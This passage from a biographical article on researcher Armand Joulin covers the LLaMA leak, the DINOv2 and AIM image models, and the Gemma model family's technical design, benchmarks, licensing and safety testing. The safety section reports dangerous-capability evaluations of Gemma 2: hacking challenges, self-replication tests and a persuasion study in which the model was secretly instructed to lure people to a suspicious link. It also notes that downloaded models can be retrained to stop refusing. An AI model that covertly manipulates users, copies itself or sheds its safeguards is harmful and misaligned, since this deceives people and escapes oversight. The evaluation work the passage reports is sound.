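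In the paper, the team had argued that releasing the models would speed up research, including research on toxicity and bias, and save energy because others wouldn't need to repeat the training. After the letter, Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Inside the company, chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and FAIR head Joelle Pineau wanted a wide release for the next version, Llama 2. According to Fortune (2024), they believed this would improve the model faster and at lower cost. The leaked LLaMA had already become popular with developers, who liked having a strong model for free.

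Much of this case doesn't rebut the senators' objections. Faster and cheaper improvement has no bearing on fraud, and Meta could have supported research on toxicity by giving the weights only to researchers, as it had originally planned. But the senators were mostly predicting harm. In their letter, as quoted in MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*, they wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals using LLaMA, which is weaker than evidence that they had done so. The senators' best argument was that a release is permanent. Once copies were on BitTorrent, Meta couldn't recall them, however careful its later policies were.

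Meta released Llama 2 with open weights in July 2023. Its policy may since have changed. Keegan and Molla of Sherwood News summarise later press reports that the company was switching to closed models (*Reports: Meta training its new AI using rival models*). Joulin appears to have made no public comment on the leak or the letter. The LLaMA paper's case for openness is a joint statement by fourteen people.

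### DINOv2

Joulin's part in DINOv2 is clearer, since *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) lists him in the project's "core team" and as one of five contacts for correspondence. The team wanted features that would work for almost any visual task without further training the network.

Earlier self-supervised methods had done best on ImageNet, a small and tidy collection. When researchers scaled them up to random internet images, the features usually got worse. The DINOv2 team built a larger collection that was still tidy:

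1. They gathered 1.2 billion distinct images from a web crawl and used an existing self-supervised network to compute an embedding for each one.
2. They deleted near-duplicates, along with anything that closely matched a test image from the benchmarks they planned to use.
3. For each image in a set of trusted collections, such as ImageNet and Google Landmarks, they retrieved the most similar web images, typically four. For small collections, they sampled from the cluster of web images nearest to each trusted one.

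The processing took less than two days and produced a dataset of 142 million images. The idea came partly from CCNet, which had ranked web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia.

To test the curation, the team trained the same network on 142 million random images from the same source. With a linear classifier on frozen features, ImageNet accuracy was 85.8% for the curated set and 83.3% for the random one. On iNaturalist 2018, which tests recognition of plant and animal species, the scores were 82.3% and 68.0%. Random images were slightly better for segmenting scenes. The curated set did about as well on ImageNet as ImageNet-22k, a 14-million-image version of ImageNet, and one point better on iNaturalist.

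The pipeline needs no labels, but it depends on human judgment, because it selects pictures similar to those people chose for ImageNet and the other trusted collections.

Training kept DINO's student and its averaged teacher, and added a second task from a method called iBOT. The student sees an image with some patches hidden, the teacher sees all of it, and the student must match the teacher's output for the hidden patches. Both tasks use the loss

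L = −Σ p_t log p_s

where p_t and p_s are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each of a large set of prototypes. For a given teacher output, the loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The hidden-patch task mattered most for fine detail. Without it, the score for scene segmentation fell from 47.1 to 44.2. To prevent collapse, the team replaced DINO's centring with the even division over prototypes from SwAV.

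Much of the remaining work was engineering. The new code ran about twice as fast as iBOT's and used a third of the memory, which made it practical to train a vision transformer with 1.1 billion parameters. The team then distilled it into smaller models. One with about 300 million parameters reached 86.3% on ImageNet, compared with 84.5% when trained from scratch.

The 1.1B DINOv2 model reached 86.5% on ImageNet with a linear classifier, against 82.3% for iBOT. It was about level with OpenCLIP, an open model trained on two billion captioned images, which scored 86.2%. DINOv2 was well ahead on iNaturalist 2018 (81.6% against 73.0%), but OpenCLIP was better at recognising objects in paintings, cartoons and other renderings (87.8% against 78.8%). Captions may help there, since people use the word "dog" for both a photograph and a cartoon of one. Meta made the DINOv2 code and models available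 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, came out in August 2025, when Joulin was at Google, and dblp does not list it among his papers. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni and colleagues (2025) addressed the way the features of individual patches get worse when large models train for a long time. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, measures how similar each patch in an image is to every other patch. It trains the student to keep these similarities close to those from an earlier version of the teacher, saved before the decline. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), a medical-imaging paper, reports that the largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters and that its training data was drawn from about 17 billion public Instagram images. The final training set had 1.689 billion images. *UltraBench 2* (2026) used the DINOv3 models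 as a baseline for ultrasound images.

### Leaving Meta

Only Joulin's papers indicate when he left Meta. The DINOv2 paper, first posted in April 2023, lists a Meta email address for him. A paper from January 2024 has the note "Work done while at Apple. Now at Google DeepMind" beside his name. His time at Apple therefore probably lasted less than nine months, which may be why short biographies omit it.

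His reasons for leaving are unknown, though FAIR was having trouble keeping its language researchers. According to McKay's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, which summarises a 2023 report by the news site The Information, the Paris team building LLaMA felt short of computing power compared with a mostly American team working on OPT, a 175B model. Antoine Bordes, whom McKay calls FAIR's Paris head, resigned a week before LLaMA's release, exhausted by working California hours. Meta then dropped OPT and put members of both teams on Llama 2. More than half of LLaMA's fourteen authors had left by September 2023, according to a passage from The Information quoted on Slashdot. McKay doesn't name Joulin, so the dispute is only a possible reason for his departure.

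Lample left in 2023 to found Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, with Timothée Lacroix, another LLaMA author, and Arthur Mensch from DeepMind. LLMpeople, an online directory, wrongly lists Joulin as Mistral's cofounder and chief scientist, which are Lample's titles. Touvron stayed at Meta and was first author of the Llama 2 paper. Grave probably went to Apple too, since dblp lists a paper by Grave and Joulin from November 2023 and another from 2024 with several Apple researchers. That November Grave also became a founding researcher of Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris.

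### AIM: predicting images in order

Joulin's main publication from Apple is *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (January 2024), on which he is the last author. In it, El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024) asked whether the method behind language models would also work for images. Alaaeldin El-Nouby, the first author, had worked on DINOv2 at Meta and joined Apple in August 2023, according to El-Nouby's website.

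A language model predicts each token from the ones before it. AIM, short for autoregressive image models, cuts a picture into a grid of patches and goes through them row by row, predicting the pixels of each patch from the patches it has already seen. The loss for one picture is the average squared error,

(1/K) Σₖ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖²

where K is the number of patches, xₖ holds the real pixel values of patch k and x̂ₖ is the prediction. Someone who sees the top half of a dog can make a fair guess at the bottom half, and a network that learns to do the same must pick up something about the shapes of dogs.

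This task avoids the collapse that DeepCluster, SwAV and DINO needed safeguards against, because AIM's targets are real pixels and a constant prediction would get most of them wrong. The Apple team also trained models of every size with the same settings, without the usual tricks for keeping large vision models stable.

When a model predicts patches in order, each patch can draw only on earlier ones during training, but people using the finished features want each patch to draw on the whole image. The researchers therefore let a random number of patches at the start of each image draw on one another, and measured the error only on the rest. After this training, they could let every patch draw on the whole image without the usual loss of accuracy.

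They trained AIM models from 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on two billion images. Accuracy rose with model size and the amount of data, with no sign of levelling off. The 7B model reached 84.0% on ImageNet with its features frozen. DINOv2 had reached 86.5% with about a sixth of the parameters and a simpler classifier, so AIM's appeal lay in its simplicity and its prospects at larger scale.

The data that El-Nouby and colleagues call "uncurated" was partly curated. The two billion images were the 15% of a larger pool that best matched their captions, and the team drew a fifth of the training samples from ImageNet, the source of their main test.

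They also doubted that DINOv2's approach would improve as steadily with scale as language models do. DINOv3 later scaled that approach to almost as many parameters as AIM's largest model, though it needed Gram anchoring to keep the patch features from deteriorating. Apple released a second version of AIM in November 2024, and Joulin was not one of its authors.

dblp also lists a 2024 paper, *Whispering Experts*, that Joulin wrote with Xavier Suau and others on reducing toxic output by intervening on a language model's neurons. It probably dates from the Apple period as well, and it is one of the few papers on Joulin's list that is mainly about preventing harm from language models.

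## Google DeepMind and the Gemma models, 2024 to December 2026

Joulin was at Google DeepMind by January 2024, when the AIM paper listed it as his new employer. By March he was one of the leads of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training code. Gemma models draw on the research behind Gemini, Google's main family of closed models, but are small enough to run on phones, laptops and single graphics cards.

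### Joulin's role

The contributor lists show Joulin's position most clearly in the first two generations of Gemma. The first technical report, *Gemma* (2024), names Joulin, Noah Fiedel and Evan Senter as leads, and *Gemma 2* (2024) names Joulin as the only lead.

The available author list for Gemma 3 has no role headings. It appears in *Portrait of Rishabh Agarwal*, a profile of one coauthor by Mila, a Montreal AI institute, and ends with Olivier Bachem, Joulin, Alek Andreev, Cassidy Hardin, Robert Dadashi and Léonard Hussenot. Gemma 2's list ended with technical advisers, then the lead, then the technical leads. If the team kept that order, Joulin led Gemma 3 as well. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) names no leads and lists Joulin alphabetically among more than 70 core contributors.

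| | Joulin | Dadashi | Hussenot | Bachem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | One of three leads | Core contributor | Core contributor | Contributor |
| Gemma 2 | Sole lead | Technical lead | Core contributor | Core contributor |
| Gemma 3 | Probably lead | Probably technical lead | Probably technical lead | Probably technical adviser |
| Gemma 4 | Core contributor | Core contributor | Core contributor | Core contributor |

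Dadashi and Hussenot have had narrower jobs than Joulin. Both work on post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Dadashi writes in *Robert Dadashi's Homepage* that he has led post-training for Gemma since late 2023, and he lists the models up to Gemma 3n, a 2025 version for mobile devices. Hussenot also says that he leads the Gemma post-training team, in *Léonard Hussenot*, a personal page from 2026. He may have taken over before Gemma 4, or the two may share the work. Bachem's responsibilities are unclear.

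Joulin's title at DeepMind has been distinguished scientist, but it is unclear whether he still holds that title or the Gemma post. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running DeepMind from Demis Hassabis on August 5, 2026, and Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat left to found a company called Discovery Loop, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. Dean and Vinyals had been among Gemma's executive sponsors. Joulin is not one of the four founders, but this is only weak evidence that his job stayed the same.

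### Gemma 1 and 2: learning from a larger model

The first Gemma models, with 2B and 7B parameters, went much further than LLaMA in training small models on a lot of text. The 7B model, which actually has 8.5 billion parameters, was trained on six trillion tokens, or about 700 per parameter, nearly five times the ratio for LLaMA-7B. It averaged 56.9% over 18 tests, against 54.5% for Mistral 7B, from the company Lample had cofounded, and 52.4% for Meta's Llama 2 13B. Its biggest advantage was in mathematics. It scored 46.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 35.4% for Mistral.

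By the time it built Gemma 2, the team thought that adding more training text was helping little. Other developers were using up to 15 trillion tokens to improve small models by a point or two. The team used distillation so that the model would learn more from each token.

In ordinary pretraining, the model receives "She poured the coffee into her" and must predict the next word in the original text, such as "cup". Every other word counts as equally wrong. In distillation, a larger teacher model receives the same words and might give "cup" a probability of 70%, "mug" 25% and "shoe" almost nothing. The student learns to match all these probabilities using the same kind of loss as DINOv2, but here the teacher has already been trained.

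To test distillation, the team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens with and without a 7B teacher. Its average score on three benchmarks was 67.7 with the teacher and 60.3 without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation because it leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher over all that text. The extra compute is probably worthwhile for a company that already has large models and wants a small one that millions of people will run.

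The team trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 by distillation and the 27B version from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. The 27B model scored 75.2% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, compared with 79.2% for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

### Gemma 3: images and longer documents

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distilled models with 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters. All but the smallest accept images. A separate encoder network converts each image into 256 vectors, which the language model processes like tokens. The team chose SigLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, rather than a self-supervised one like Joulin's DINOv2. The encoder accepts only squares of 896 by 896 pixels, and resizing a long receipt to fit can make its text unreadable. When necessary, the software therefore cuts the image into several squares and enlarges each one.

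The other main change let the models process up to 128,000 tokens at once (32,000 for the 1B version), compared with about 8,000 for Gemma 2. Memory was the obstacle to longer inputs. In each attention layer, a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and uses them to relate later tokens to earlier text. Storing these vectors in a KV cache avoids recomputing them for each new token, but the cache grows with the length of the text.

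Most of Gemma 3's layers are local, meaning that each token can look back only 1,024 tokens. Every sixth layer is global and can look back over everything. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the caches for six layers compare as follows:

- six global layers: 6 × 131,072 = 786,432 pairs of vectors
- five local layers and one global: 5 × 1,024 + 131,072 = 136,192 pairs

The second design needs about a sixth of the memory. Gemma 2 had already alternated local and global layers, but in equal numbers and with a local span of 4,096 tokens. In the team's experiments, moving to five local layers for each global one barely changed how well the model predicted text.

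A model that predicts text well on average may still use long documents poorly. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts, Gemma 3 27B scored 91.1% at 32,000 tokens and 66.0% at 128,000. Gemma 4 31B kept the five-to-one pattern and scored 96.4% at 128,000, so the pattern probably didn't cause Gemma 3's drop.

### Gemma 4: thinking, experts and no encoder

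Google released the 31B version of Gemma 4 in April 2026, according to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026). The family also includes a 26B model and two small models for phones, E2B and E4B. A 12B model followed in June.

All of them have a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. This helps with problems that take many steps, because each token adds a round of computation and a result the model can use later, but the user waits longer for the answer.

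The 26B model is a mixture of experts, in which parts of the network consist of many smaller networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Only 3.8 billion parameters are active at a time, so the model runs at about the speed of a 4B model, though the computer must still hold all 26 billion in memory. It nearly equals the 31B model on AIME 2026, an American mathematics contest for school students, with 88.3% against 89.2%. It falls well behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with 8.7% against 19.5%.

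The 12B model handles images and sound without an encoder. It cuts a picture into patches of 48 by 48 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch contains 6,912 numbers. One matrix multiplication turns these into a vector the size of a word embedding, and the model adds the patch's position. This step uses 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million in the encoder of the larger models. For sound, the model treats each 40-millisecond slice as 640 numbers and converts them in a similar way. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented the 12B as a model for laptops.

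Removing the encoder works better for some images than others. On questions about infographics, the 12B model scores 88.4% at the highest image resolution, close to the 26B model's 89.3%. With a quarter as many image tokens, its score falls to 58.7%, while the 26B model's falls to 77.8%. The two models differ in other ways, but an encoder seems to help with small text.

Gemma 4's design also allows a further cut in the size of the KV cache. In the global layers of the three larger models, the keys also serve as the values, except for a quarter of each key that the model alters to record the token's position. A program can therefore store 640 numbers per attention head instead of 1,024, a saving of 37.5%. Users may not have benefited yet. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) reports that searches in October and November 2026, which covered the main programs for running such models,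 including DeepMind's own Gemma library, found none that stored the shared numbers only once.

### How much better is Gemma 4?

Gemma 4 31B is close in size to Gemma 3 27B but scores far higher on every test in the table. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 in thinking mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 89.2 | 20.8 | Yes |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.0 | 29.1 | Yes |
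| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 42.4 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 85.2 | 67.6 | Yes |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 96.4 | 66.0 | No |
| LOFT (retrieving texts from a long input) | 79.5 | 8.6 | No |

The first four rows compare Gemma 4, which reasons at length, with Gemma 3, which has no thinking mode and was never trained to reason that way. The team gives no AIME score for Gemma 4 with thinking switched off, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 68-point gain comes from thinking. The last two rows show that Gemma 4 also improved in other ways. Memorised answers probably don't explain the AIME result, since Gemma 4's pretraining data ends in January 2025, a year before the contest.

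The gap looks much smaller on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. On June 19, 2026, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 and Gemma 3 27B had 1366. Under the Elo formula used for such ratings, an 85-point lead means people would prefer the newer model about 62% of the time. Many of the questions people ask on Arena are probably easy enough for both models to answer well.

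### Gemma among open-weight models

Seven open-weight models ranked above Gemma 4 31B on Arena that June, led by GLM 5.1 with a score of 1475. Each was a mixture of experts with at least 744 billion total parameters, far too large for a home computer. Gemma 4 31B was the highest-rated open model that was dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. It was appealing because it scored within 24 points of GLM 5.1 at a small fraction of the size.

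That ranking is old for this field, and Gemma 4 has probably slipped since. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still presented Gemma 4 as the current generation. The models are certainly popular. In August, *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced that Gemma had passed one billion downloads, though one user can account for many downloads.

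Google also builds specialised models on Gemma. Google Research's *Tris Warkentin*, a staff page, lists Joulin as a co-author of VaultGemma, a 1B model from 2025. Its developers trained it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the model. EmbeddingGemma, from the same year, produces text embeddings for uses such as search. The newest model, CellGemma, is based on Gemma 4 and predicts how cells respond to drugs, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*.

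### Licence and safety tests

Google released the earlier Gemma generations under its own terms of use, which included a list of prohibited uses. Gemma 4, like DINOv2, has the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify, redistribute and sell the model and has no such list. According to his Google Cloud speaker biography, Olivier Lacombe, the product manager for Gemma, led the launch under this licence. Joulin's part in choosing the licence is unknown.

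The old terms may have given Google legal grounds to act against a company that misused Gemma, but they offered little protection against criminals. The team had admitted this in the first *Gemma* report: "we cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent".

The Gemma 4 team tested the models without safety filters, the separate programs that block harmful requests or answers in a hosted service. This is the right choice for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without filters. The team found few violations of Google's policies on topics such as hate speech and dangerous instructions, and fewer than with Gemma 3, but published no figures.

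The *Gemma 2* report had given much more information about dangerous abilities. The 27B model solved 34 of 76 fairly easy hacking challenges, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemma model solved one of 13 harder challenges and none of another 13. It also failed all ten tests of its ability to copy itself to other machines and acquire resources. In a persuasion study, it was secretly instructed to get people to click a suspicious link, and 34% did. The Gemma 4 report mentions Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, but gives no results of this kind, although Gemma 4 is far better at programming than Gemma 2.

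### Releasing something that cannot be recalled

If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter, ban a user or shut it down. None of this works on weights that people have already downloaded, as Meta found after the LLaMA leak. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Testing without filters doesn't account for this retraining, because the tests still measure the model as Google released it. The Gemma 4 report describes no tests on versions retrained for misuse.

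The Gemma team has accepted the premises of this objection since its first report, where it called the release irreversible and acknowledged that nobody had yet established a framework for evaluating the harms of open models. It argued that more capable systems were already available, so Gemma would have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio". It weighed that small risk against the benefits to developers who couldn't afford to train a model and to researchers who need access to the weights, including those working on safety. The Gemma 2 team repeated the argument and added that it had received no reports of malicious use. For Gemma 4, the stated standard is that the benefits must "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks".

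The reply is strongest for someone with enough computing power to run a larger and better open model instead, and weaker where Gemma's small size is the attraction. The compressed E2B model takes up 0.8 gigabytes and can run offline on a phone, so comparing it with a 744B model that needs a server is a poor way to judge what it adds. The absence of reported misuse is also poor evidence, because Google cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. Every developer of open models can also defend a release by pointing to the others, so each release may add little risk while the total keeps growing.

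In the first report, the team suggested it might become more cautious as the models became more capable, through longer testing, staggered releases or other forms of access. Google has since moved to a more permissive licence. That could be a reasonable response to two years without known disasters, but the Gemma 4 report doesn't explain the change in terms of risk.

### Joulin's own statements

Joulin appears to have published no essay, talk or interview since 2024 explaining his views on open models, AI safety or regulation. His X profile describes his jobs and projects. The arguments in the Gemma reports come from large teams at a company with a commercial interest in the models, so they are not evidence of his own views.
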